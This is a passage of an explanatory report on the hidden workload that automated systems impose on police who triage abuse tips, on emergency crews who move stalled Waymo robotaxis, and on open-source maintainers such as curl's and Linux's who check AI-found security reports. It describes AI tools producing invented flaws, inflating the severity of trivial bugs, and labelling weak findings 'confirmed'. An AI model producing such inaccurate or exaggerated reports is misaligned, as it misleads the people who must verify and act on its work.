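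Pfefferkorn, in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a longer report on the same 66 interviews, describes how two tips can look almost identical to an officer when only one of them would lead to someone who is abusing a child. Techdirt quotes the report as saying that people in the field believe more than 5% of tips would uncover hands-on abuse if police investigated them fully. This figure is an impression rather than a measurement, but if it is right, twenty full investigations would find at least one such case on average, and few people would consider the rest wasted.

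Police cannot fully investigate every tip, and once they have more than they can handle, extra tips may cause them to find fewer abused children. Suppose a task force can investigate 50 reports a day. A company with a strict detector sends 50, of which 10 are real, and the detectives find all 10. The company then loosens the detector and sends 200, of which 14 are real. If the detectives cannot tell them apart and pick 50 at random, they will find three or four of the real ones on average.

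In practice, NCMEC's triage chooses reports much better than chance would, so the loss would be smaller. It would be smaller still if the company checked its reports first. If its reviewers kept 90% of the real cases among the 200 and rejected 90% of the false ones, they would pass on about 31 reports, 12 or 13 of them real. The detectives could investigate every one, and they would find more children than with the strict detector.

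Checking also has drawbacks. The reviewers in this example wrongly reject one or two real cases a day. They also delay the rest, which could be dangerous for a child like the baby in Louisiana. A company should therefore send anything that looks new and urgent at once and check it afterwards. Someone also has to look at the images, which carries the same mental health risks that moderators face. At Amazon this burden was fairly small compared with the benefit, because all but 4,376 of the 1.1 million items were false alarms.

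Companies can also reduce the work without having anyone look at more images. Yiota Souras, who testified for NCMEC, described a feature that lets a company bundle reports of one viral meme while keeping the details of every user involved. Meta began using it in March 2024, and total reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Meta was the only company using the feature when Souras testified.

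But better reports may not mean less work for the police. A detective can set aside a report with no name or location in moments, but has to act on one that has both. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* notes that X.AI sent about 135,000 reports in all of 2025 and had already sent more than 127,000 in 2026 when it replied to Grassley. Most of the 2025 reports were useless to the police when they first arrived. If most of the 2026 reports are usable on arrival, the task forces will need more detectives to follow them up.

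## Police and firefighters who deal with stopped robotaxis

A fire crew stuck behind a stopped driverless taxi has to deal with it immediately. Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo's taxis. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Waymo, which operates in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its cars usually start moving again without outside help. When they don't, a police officer, firefighter or dispatcher who is already busy often has to deal with them.

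### From the remote assistant to the fire crew

Waymo (2026) described its normal procedure in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. When the car's software cannot decide what to do, it sends a request to a *remote assistant*, a person at a screen elsewhere. The assistant confirms a choice or supplies information, and the software keeps driving. For example, the car should treat a junction whose traffic lights have lost power as a four-way stop, but it may first send a request for an assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. The car stays where it is until the assistant answers, which Waymo says usually happens promptly.

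Waiting is a sensible default for one car that might otherwise drive into crossing traffic. It works badly when the car is in front of a fire engine, or when hundreds of cars send requests at once.

If the assistant cannot get the car moving, someone has to go to it. Waymo has field staff for this, but a fire crew may already be next to the car. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes the steps firefighters then take, each of which takes someone away from the emergency they came for. They first try hand signals. If those fail, they talk to Waymo through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. If Waymo's agent cannot move the car remotely, the agent can release the controls so that a firefighter can get in and drive it away.

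Sometimes Waymo calls the police. The Machine Herald (2026), a site written by an AI model, cites a TechCrunch report about a grass fire beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, in August 2025. Highway patrol officers were sending traffic back the way it had come, but a Waymo could not do this. A remote assistant called 911, and an officer spent about 30 minutes taking the car to a park-and-ride. This account is weaker evidence than the original report, but the events match the procedure that San Francisco describes.

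### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with the dark lights for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. The assistants who answer them took longer to respond, and some cars sat waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began to park its cars or call them back.

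Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

Waymo cautions that not all 1,593 stops were obstructions, since some of the cars were only waiting in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. That is fair, but the 96% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes and then drove on would count towards it just like one that paused for two minutes. The commission's judge had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations in its answer.

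The city's filing, two weeks later, describes three cases in which Waymo's cars got in the way of the fire department:

- The first crew to reach the electrical substation behind the power cut, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff rang Waymo at 5:28 to ask it to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.
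- Firefighters went to a working fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 pm, and the city told driverless-car companies to avoid the area. A Waymo that was blocking the whole of Grant Avenue then stopped a second unit. A dispatcher rang Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

Dispatchers bore much of the burden. They called Waymo's emergency line 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. Calls averaged five minutes, and the longest lasted 53. San Francisco's 911 centre took 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than usual, so it could hardly spare anyone to wait on hold. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly. He had done the same in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

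Waymo's cars were still on the streets after the company suspended its passenger service. Reports about them peaked after the suspension, between 6 and 8 pm.

### Why the burden is hard to measure

Waymo and the city counted different things, so their figures for the same evening range from two to 1,593:

| What they counted | Number | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Waymo |
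| Stops that ended with someone retrieving the car | up to 64 | The city, working from Waymo's percentage |
| Separate incidents reported with a location | 42 | The city |
| Cars that responders moved | at least 4 | The city |
| Cars that responders moved | 2 | Waymo |

There were 42 incidents, up from six the previous Saturday, so the power cut made the problem much worse. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car, and a fifth mentioned emergency services. Seven were about cars blocking buses or trams, one of which was 41 minutes late.

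SFMTA thinks its figures are too low. The city designed its records to run emergency services, not to evaluate robotaxis, and firefighters who have just moved a car return to the fire instead of filling in a form. Transit controllers reported more blocked vehicles by word of mouth than anyone wrote down. The power cut also caused delays, and the records often don't show which delays were due to it and which were due to the cars.

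Staff hours are a fairly good measure of the burden on detectives who read tips, but they would be misleading here because they leave out the harm a delay can do to a patient. The 31 phone calls come to less than half a shift for one dispatcher, and moving four cars may have taken less than that. But a 40-minute delay could kill someone whose heart has stopped, while it would hardly matter to someone with a broken wrist. The filing does not describe the patient's condition.

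A better measure would be how many minutes stopped cars delayed emergency vehicles. The city has the dispatch times, and Waymo knows where, when and for how long each car stopped. Waymo claims confidentiality for these details in its quarterly reports to the commission, and stressed that publishing the December totals did not waive that claim. The city has asked the commission to reject confidentiality for stops on public roads. The case for publication seems strong, since anyone on the pavement can see a stopped car, although competitors might also learn a good deal from a full log about where Waymo operates.

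At the hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, the emergency management chief who complained that responders had become Waymo's roadside assistance, said she did not think this was tenable (Fortune, 2026). By then, Waymo had made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alarm, and staff can mark a whole area as blacked out so that the cars there need less help. Both changes address the cause of the overload in December, but they would do less in an earthquake, when roads, phone networks and traffic lights might all fail together. The city wants companies to rehearse such emergencies with it.

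### The Austin shooting

The day before that hearing, a gunman opened fire on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. A bystander filmed a Waymo stopped across the road, surrounded by emergency lights. The car blocked the road for more than a minute and an ambulance turned around, according to *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026). An officer spoke to Waymo's operator, got into the car and drove it into a parking garage. The officer did this within a minute and a half of arriving, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

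The delay seems to have done little harm. An ambulance service spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) said the car had briefly impeded one ambulance, without a significant effect on patients. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and a nearby officer assisted, according to Witherite Law, citing CBS News Texas. Both accounts could be true, since a car halfway through a U-turn takes up more of the road than one parked along it. City officials later said as many as five Waymos had blocked responders that night, according to a news summary in the AI Incident Database. Waymo declined an invitation to discuss the matter with the city council's public safety committee.

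Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) that people are imperfect drivers but have an "amazing ability to muddle through" unfamiliar situations, where machine learning does worst. A mass shooting is one such situation, but Austin's officials also described trouble in more ordinary emergencies. A police lieutenant told The Austin Chronicle that the cars were obeying traffic signals more than they obeyed the officers directing traffic. In October 2025, a Waymo drove into a fire scene and backed over a hose. The car got stuck when the hose filled with pressurized water, so firefighters had to deal with the car as well as the fire.

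Austin's public dashboard listed complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymos since July 2024, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). That is about two a week, though some complaints came from people who were merely annoyed.

### Sleeping passengers and open doors

Much of this work is routine. In nine months, Austin had 99 calls about passengers asleep in driverless cars. A human taxi driver would turn round and wake the passenger. Waymo's support staff can speak to riders through the car, but if a rider doesn't answer, they cannot safely assume that the rider is asleep rather than unconscious from a stroke or an overdose, so somebody has to open the door and check.

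These calls are welfare checks, and most are probably harmless false alarms. At 20 minutes each, 99 of them would take 33 hours, which a city the size of Austin can handle, but the number will grow with the fleet. Waymo could reduce it by sending its own staff to passengers who stir but will not get out, and calling ambulances only for those who do not respond.

Waymo has reportedly paid delivery workers to close doors that passengers left open, since the car cannot leave until someone shuts them. Moving a stopped car is a harder job and helps Waymo at least as much, but the police officer who does it receives only a public salary and can hardly refuse, as a delivery worker can.

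Urgency explains part of the difference, since a car blocking an ambulance can't wait ten minutes for someone to accept the job the way a car with an open door can. The same arrangement might still suit cases in between, such as a car that has stalled in a side street and is only holding up traffic. The nearest trained person could move it for a fee, without the police having to come.

### What Waymo says in its defence

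Waymo says responders asked for the ability to move its cars themselves. The request makes sense, because an officer on the spot will nearly always be quicker than a technician on the other side of the city. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas non-profit that campaigns for safer transport, made a similar point to The Texas Tribune after the shooting, saying that four years earlier no officer could have got into such a car and driven it off. Waymo has trained many responders and offers training wherever it operates. But a firefighter who wants to be able to move a car in an emergency has not agreed to do so routinely, and the training takes up working hours.

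More broadly, Waymo argues that its cars crash less, so emergency services get fewer calls. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. These are Waymo's own comparisons, and the official crash count is of little use for checking them. Driverless-car companies reported 927 crashes to the federal regulator in 12 months, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, but that total covers the whole industry and doesn't show how bad the crashes were or who was at fault.

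According to the committee's analysis, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers on the same roads would have had four injury crashes per million miles, or 246 over that distance. If Waymo had 82% fewer, as claimed, it would have had about 44, and emergency services would have had roughly 200 fewer injury crashes to deal with.

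However, Waymo's cars carried passengers for only 32.3 million of those miles. Human drivers covering only those miles would have had about 129 injury crashes, which reduces the number avoided to 85. That estimate is probably too pessimistic because ordinary taxis also drive empty, though some of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or walked.

An injury crash can easily occupy a police car, an ambulance and a fire engine for an hour each. Even 85 fewer such crashes would free about 255 crew-hours, far more than responders spent moving Waymos in the documented cases. If the company's crash figures are roughly right, its cars probably save emergency services more time than they take. This is a good reason to want more of the cars on the road, but it does not excuse delaying an ambulance. A car does not need to ignore a police officer's hand signals to avoid crashes, so Waymo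 should be able to fix the problem without losing the benefit.

### Thirty seconds to pick up the phone

In AB 1777, the California Legislature (2024) required driverless-car companies to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials from 1 July 2026, and to fit each car with a two-way voice link. When emergency officials send a company a message marking out an area, the company has two minutes to tell its cars to leave or avoid it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the detailed rules in April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They require companies to answer responders within 30 seconds and let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, routes, speed or the weather its cars drive in.

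The person who answers the call must know where the company's cars are and be able to immobilise a car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. A company must certify that it meets these requirements before the DMV will renew its permit or let it expand.

The 30-second rule would have spared San Francisco's dispatchers most of their time on hold, but it would not necessarily have helped the delayed ambulance. Staff seem to have reached Waymo at 5:28, since they asked it to move the car, and 27 minutes later they were still asking when anyone would come. The two-minute rule has a similar gap, because it requires the company to send an instruction, which a car that is lost or sitting on a fire hose cannot follow.

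### The federal letter and the Texas rules

In a July 2026 letter to developers, the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), said it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with responders. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to react to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, pointed out that human drivers who obstruct responders face fines and even jail. He also rejected a common industry defence, writing that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

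The letter was severe in tone but imposed no rule, fine or repair deadline. In it, NHTSA asked developers to put their resources into the problem immediately and promised meetings by the end of the month. The companies had reason to take it seriously because NHTSA can order recalls for safety defects. Fortune reported in May that the United States had no federal law on driverless cars and that a House bill to create one was still a draft.

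Texas cities cannot regulate driverless cars, so Austin could hold a meeting about the shooting and invite Waymo, but could not impose conditions on the company. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 2807, requires companies to get state authorisation before they carry passengers without a driver, and to tell responders how to deal with their cars. Telling responders how to move a car makes the work quicker, but also confirms that moving it is their job. The state can suspend a company whose cars endanger the public.

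### The 30-minute penalty

The California penalty that made news in October 2026 comes from SB 1246, a state law that the legislature passed in August and Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September. Damon Conklin of Cal Cities, an association of the state's cities that supported the bill, explained in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) that it was meant to fill a gap in the law, because companies had no duty to send anyone to help when their cars crashed or blocked a road.

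The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), creates that duty from 1 July 2028. A company must immediately send a *local incident technician* when it learns that one of its cars is stuck and causing an obstruction, or when an emergency official asks for one. The technician must have the authority and ability to drive or tow the car away. The DMV must set guidelines by the same date on how quickly technicians should arrive. If a fault stops many cars at once, the company must tell the local authorities where they are.

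A city or county can sue a company that breaks these rules and keep any penalty the court imposes:

- up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or give the required notice;
- up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency or police work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician.

The court must consider how serious the obstruction was and whether it had happened before, and it may also consider events beyond the company's control. After a citywide power cut, a company would surely argue that the outage was beyond its control, but San Francisco could answer that dark traffic lights are foreseeable.

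The 30 minutes start when the official asks for a technician, not when the car stops. The ambulance delay in December might have barely qualified, because the staff who called at 5:28 were still waiting at 5:55. The company would have owed nothing for the obstruction in Austin, because an officer moved the car in 90 seconds. The larger penalty, which would bring the city $10,000, never applies when responders solve the problem quickly themselves. Fire crews won't wait half an hour in an emergency, so responders will go on moving the cars in the most urgent cases. The law should help most with cars that are in the way but not blocking an ambulance.

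Opponents thought the bill unnecessary. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* argued in April 2026 that the DMV had spent a year consulting on its own rules and that the bill would interfere with them. The legislature removed some of the more rigid parts, including a requirement for at least one remote worker for every three passenger cars. The final law instead requires each company to have enough capacity for the largest number of simultaneous requests it predicts in its own planning. But a company that had planned for an ordinary Saturday would have met this rule and still run short of assistants on 20 December. A separate clause partly addresses this problem by requiring that assistants be able to respond immediately to every request.

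The law should also make the burden easier to measure. Companies will have to give the DMV records of obstructions and of how fast their technicians arrive, and the DMV will publish a quarterly summary for each company. The records will not include the time that officers and firefighters spend on the cars, so cities that want this data will have to log it themselves. Dispatchers could do this by adding one code to each call.

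### The November freeway order

In May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones that were closed to traffic, and the company paused its freeway rides. In June it filed a recall that described more than a dozen such cases, and it resumed freeway rides later that year.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic while others cleared debris, a routine manoeuvre that protects the people standing on the road. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes how a driverless Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars. The officers had to use their own vehicles to close the gap, and the car went back to its lane.

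The DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on California's freeways starting 11 November. It found "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because the cars kept entering construction zones despite restrictions and repairs after the May incidents, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Waymo said nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and called the episodes largely isolated. It then stopped its driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply. It kept driving on ordinary streets and testing on freeways with a trained person at the wheel.

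Waymo must show the DMV that its software reliably detects construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can get its freeway permission back. By mid-November, the DMV had given no date for restoring it. The order probably does more for responders than the $10,000 penalty, because it keeps the cars off freeways until Waymo has fixed them, and Waymo loses fares in the meantime. But the order came six months after the first restrictions, during which road crews and highway patrol officers had to keep watching for the cars themselves.

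## Volunteer programmers who check security flaws found by AI

Many of the programmers who check AI-written security reports are unpaid, unlike the highway patrol officers who watch for stray robotaxis. These programmers are *maintainers*, who look after free software that anyone may use, copy and change. Companies build this software into their products, so a security flaw in one small project can put millions of people at risk.

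The best-documented case is curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. On 5 November 2026, its maintainers got an automated email from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listing 45 security vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, says he passed the reports on over several days to soften the impact on his colleagues. The project had asked Anthropic for this scan, but most of the reports curl receives come from strangers.

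### From report to repair

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, for example to read private data or run their own code on someone else's computer. In *The pressure*, Stenberg lists what he does when someone reports one. He verifies the claim, judges how serious it is, writes a *patch* (a change to the code that removes the flaw) and works out when the mistake entered the software. He then writes an advisory explaining the problem to users. Throughout, he has to discuss the details with the reporter and the rest of the security team.

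A flaw is much easier to verify if the report includes a *reproducer*, a script or small program that triggers it. Otherwise, a maintainer has to write one, because the project also needs it to test the repair. A confirmed flaw gets a number in the CVE system, a public catalogue that companies use to check whether they are running vulnerable software. According to curl's disclosure policy, only a handful of trusted people receive private reports.

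Stenberg has worked on curl full-time since 2019, paid for by companies that buy support contracts, so he is not a volunteer. The companies pay for only some of the team. He is still a bystander in the sense used here because he doesn't own the AI systems whose findings he checks.

Stenberg explains in *ignore the slop* why he can't follow the common advice to throw the AI reports away ("slop" is slang for worthless AI output). Many of the reports describe real flaws, which are dangerous no matter how they were found, and attackers can run the same tools. No law requires curl to fix anything, but it would lose its reputation if it stopped, and some of its developers have promised their customers secure software. Refusing to give minor flaws a CVE number would not work either, he says, because the reporter can appeal and someone else will then issue the number.

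Maintainers also can't tell which reports are worthless without examining them, so they do most of the work before they know whether a report was worth examining.

### The invented reports of 2024 and 2025

In April 2019, the curl project began paying people who reported real vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports. The scheme worked well for years. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each, from a fund called the Internet Bug Bounty. None of the rewards were for checking the reports.

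In the second half of 2024, people began to submit plausible, chatbot-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg recalls in *Daniel's week* (December 2024) that he spent a Sunday afternoon that month on one of these, and that the sender complained when the team closed it as spam. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), he wrote that such reports hurt and exhausted the team. He also kept a public list of them, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl* (2025).

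In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Some of the invalid reports took a long time to disprove, and Stenberg wrote that the work was "hampering our will to live". He closed the reward scheme on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit made-up reports.

The rewards may not explain much of the rise in reports to curl. Stenberg's figures from HackerOne show that other projects that paid rewards, including Ruby and Node, had no comparable rise. Reports to curl did fall sharply in February, but curl had moved its reporting to another website at the same time, so some senders may not have found the new address. Curl moved back to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, and soon had more reports than ever.

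AI also helped curl during its worst year for slop. In August 2025, a Google team using an AI agent reported a real vulnerability. The researcher Joshua Rogers then sent several lists of suspected problems he had found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The first list had more than 200 entries and led to about 50 repairs. Rogers understood the results and worked with the team, whereas many other senders just pasted in chatbot output. The usefulness of a report depended heavily on how the sender used the tools, at least while the tools were still unreliable.

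### Better reports, and more of them

From March 2026, the invented reports almost disappeared. Reports arrived at about twice the rate of 2025, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. Many of the others described ordinary bugs. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects had noticed the same change, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, said yes. The poll was informal, and maintainers who had not noticed a change had less reason to answer, but the replies make it unlikely that closing curl's reward scheme caused the improvement.

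By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day. Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week, by choice, and now spent nearly all his days on security reports. His wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He also worried about his colleagues, and wrote that a backlog of possible security problems is itself mentally taxing. In *Daniel's week* (June 2026), he described apologising to other contributors because the reports had kept him from reviewing their work.

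The reports had become more accurate but were tiring to read. According to Stenberg, AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines, repeat themselves and often exaggerate how serious a problem is. Many describe combinations of settings that nobody would use in practice. Each fix can also lead to more work, because people feed newly announced fixes to their AI tools to look for similar mistakes nearby.

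People still had to check the findings of even the strongest models. In May 2026, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, used it to scan curl. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team examined them for several hours and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

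### What one real flaw costs

Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, suggested in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that a report might take a maintainer two to eight hours to check. If 5% of reports are valid, a project has to check 20 on average to find one real vulnerability, which takes 40 to 160 hours. If 15% are valid, it has to check between six and seven, which takes about 13 to 53 hours.

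The example below adds monthly volumes close to curl's:

| Invented example | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 15 | 30 |
| Share that are real vulnerabilities | 5% | 15% |
| Real vulnerabilities per month | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Hours of checking per real vulnerability | 40 to 160 | 13 to 53 |
| Hours of checking per month | 30 to 120 | 60 to 240 |

Each real flaw takes a third as much checking time as before, but there are six times as many to repair, so total checking time has doubled. If repairing each flaw and writing its advisory takes another ten hours, the total monthly work rises from 38–128 hours to 105–285 hours, the upper end of which is nearly two full-time jobs.

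The two-to-eight-hour range is a rough estimate, and the time probably varies with the type of report. An obviously invented flaw can take minutes to dismiss, while a subtly invented one can take longer to check than a real flaw that comes with good code for reproducing it. Whatever the exact figure, doubling the number of reports would increase the total checking time, however accurate the reports were, unless the average time per report fell by at least half.

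Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's reports described ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. If those count as useful too, nearly 60% of reports were useful, and the work came to about 3 to 14 hours per useful report.

The difference is even clearer in Anthropic's 45 findings from November. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The scanner's precision was 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for problems of any kind. Stenberg had recently raised his threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the first figure. Following the advice in one rejected finding would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were good but used the word "vulnerability" far too readily, and he said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Eleven of the reported bugs were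 still pending when he wrote.

### A month without reports

In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July. He decided to take the risk even though the project had agreed to rules that require an answer within 72 hours to some critical flaws. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he reports that no emergency arose and that the one person who emailed him a report anyway got no reply.

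The maintainers felt relieved within days. They worked on features they had neglected, improved the documentation and travelled. Some kept answering emails and writing code, but the maintainers no longer had to respond to whatever came in, the standing duty that on-call workers describe. This is one man's account of a summer holiday, without a questionnaire or a comparison group, but it suggests that the duty itself had been a large part of the burden, because stress fell while people were still partly working.

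Pausing reports is easier to defend than ignoring them, because a pause only delays them. It is still risky, because an attacker might have found the same flaws during July. Stenberg thought that unlikely but admitted in August that he could not yet know. He had kept supporting paying customers during the break and thought this might persuade worried companies to buy contracts, but none did.

By October, the main maintainers felt overloaded again, so curl changed its rules. Since 26 October, reporters have had to post flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only serious flaws stay private. Stenberg concedes that each report still takes as much work and that attackers have somewhat longer to exploit the flaws. He accepts these drawbacks because over 90% of recent submissions were clearly below high severity.

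### Duplicate reports to the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has many more developers than curl but has had much the same experience. In 2025, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its senior maintainers, counted about one AI-invented security report a week, according to LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025). Willy Tarreau, another long-time maintainer, is quoted in Willison (2026) as saying that the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week, then about ten a week, with the increase due to slop. By early 2026, it was getting five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

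That volume would take 70 to 140 hours a week at two hours per report, the low end of Robinson's estimate. Many of the reports are duplicates, which should be quicker to close, but someone still has to recognise them. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* describes maintainers spending their time pointing bug reporters to fixes that were already weeks old.

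The private list makes this worse because reporters can't see what others have sent. Secrecy is supposed to give developers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. If several people with similar tools find the same flaw on the same day, an attacker probably can too, so secrecy protects very little. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and argued that AI-found bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret".

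The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guide now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public. They should write a short plain-text report, test a reproducer and have it ready if maintainers ask for it, and propose a tested fix. Maintainers may ignore reports that don't meet these standards. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes Torvalds making the request more bluntly, asking people to "create a patch too" and not to send reports they don't understand.

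The kernel's developers have also reduced the amount of code they must keep secure. TechSpot (2026) reports that they removed old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an old telephone-line technology, which together contained dozens of known flaws. This deals efficiently with reports about code that hardly anyone uses, but anyone who still has the hardware loses support for it.

TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that concerns similar to curl's led the team behind the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards, to shut down or restrict its programme. Smaller projects may be less able to cope. Robinson said a less popular project used to get about one report a month, while some projects now get hundreds at once. He also said many senders can no longer answer questions about their reports, so maintainers have to work out the details alone.

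### What Anthropic gives back

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers could use models as capable as its own. About 50 partner organisations used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on their own systems, and Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 free software projects itself. Anthropic has six outside security firms review many of the findings, which spares maintainers some of the work. The firms reproduce the problems, reject false findings and write the reports for maintainers.

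Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, and Openwall (2026), a security mailing list archive, preserves those from May:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for one tripled. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had given some reasons for the low number of patches. Most flaws were still within the 90 days that finders usually give developers before publishing, and projects sometimes repair a flaw without announcing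 it, so the true number of patches is higher.

The 90-day explanation no longer works for the early reports, because by November maintainers had known about the 1,596 flaws from May for more than five months. Even if all 629 known patches had gone to those flaws, 967 would still have had no known patch. Some of these were surely minor and others have probably been fixed quietly, but timing alone can't explain the backlog. Anthropic has said that its findings add to an already overloaded system, and that some maintainers asked it to slow down.

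Maintainers had answered about 71% of Anthropic's reports by November, so they were reading most of them, and the shortage seems to be in repairing the flaws. The outside firms had rejected only 367 (about 6%) of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. At two to eight hours per finding, those rejections spared maintainers about 730 to 2,900 hours, though the firms' reproducers and written reports must have saved them more. Checking before sending would have stopped nearly all of Amazon's child-abuse reports, but when a detector is right 94% of the time, checking removes very little, and a finished patch helps maintainers more.

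Anthropic sent 3,225 reports, nearly two-thirds of its total, to maintainers without having the outside firms check them first. In May, it said it did this when maintainers asked for it, but its November page lists such requests as only one of the circumstances. A maintainer with time and good tools might reasonably want unfiltered findings straight away, but one who never asked for them has to check the findings as well as fix the flaws. It would help if Anthropic published how many of the 3,225 reports it sent at a maintainer's request.

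Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy promises suggested repairs where possible and a pace that maintainers can manage. Stenberg found that a few of the November patches were almost exactly right, but that most of the repairs took human work. He still wants patches, because even a nearly correct one helps the team understand the problem. Slower reporting leaves users exposed to unreported flaws for longer. By November, the outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 findings that they had not yet sent to maintainers, although other people had already reported some of these.

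Companies repair their own software much faster than volunteers repair free software. Anthropic says its customers used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At the time, it knew of only 97 patches to free software that had come from Glasswing. Anthropic attributes the difference to customers fixing their own code, while free software usually depends on volunteers. Mozilla, which employs engineers to work on Firefox, fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview.

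Large foundations can take over some of the work for volunteers. In August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many free software projects, used Claude Mythos 5 to scan 230 of its code collections in three days. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026), its security and tooling teams ran the scans after the projects had prepared for them, and the foundation is passing the findings on to the projects. This gives volunteers someone to ask questions. curl belongs to no foundation, so its maintainers had to turn Anthropic's 45 findings into separate public reports themselves.

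The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was also putting $35 million of credits into a fund for free software security, including for patching. The credits can pay for a model to draft repairs, which addresses the right problem, but maintainers presumably can't use them for living expenses. Somebody also still has to decide whether a drafted repair is safe to ship to billions of devices.

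### Flaws fixed before attackers use them

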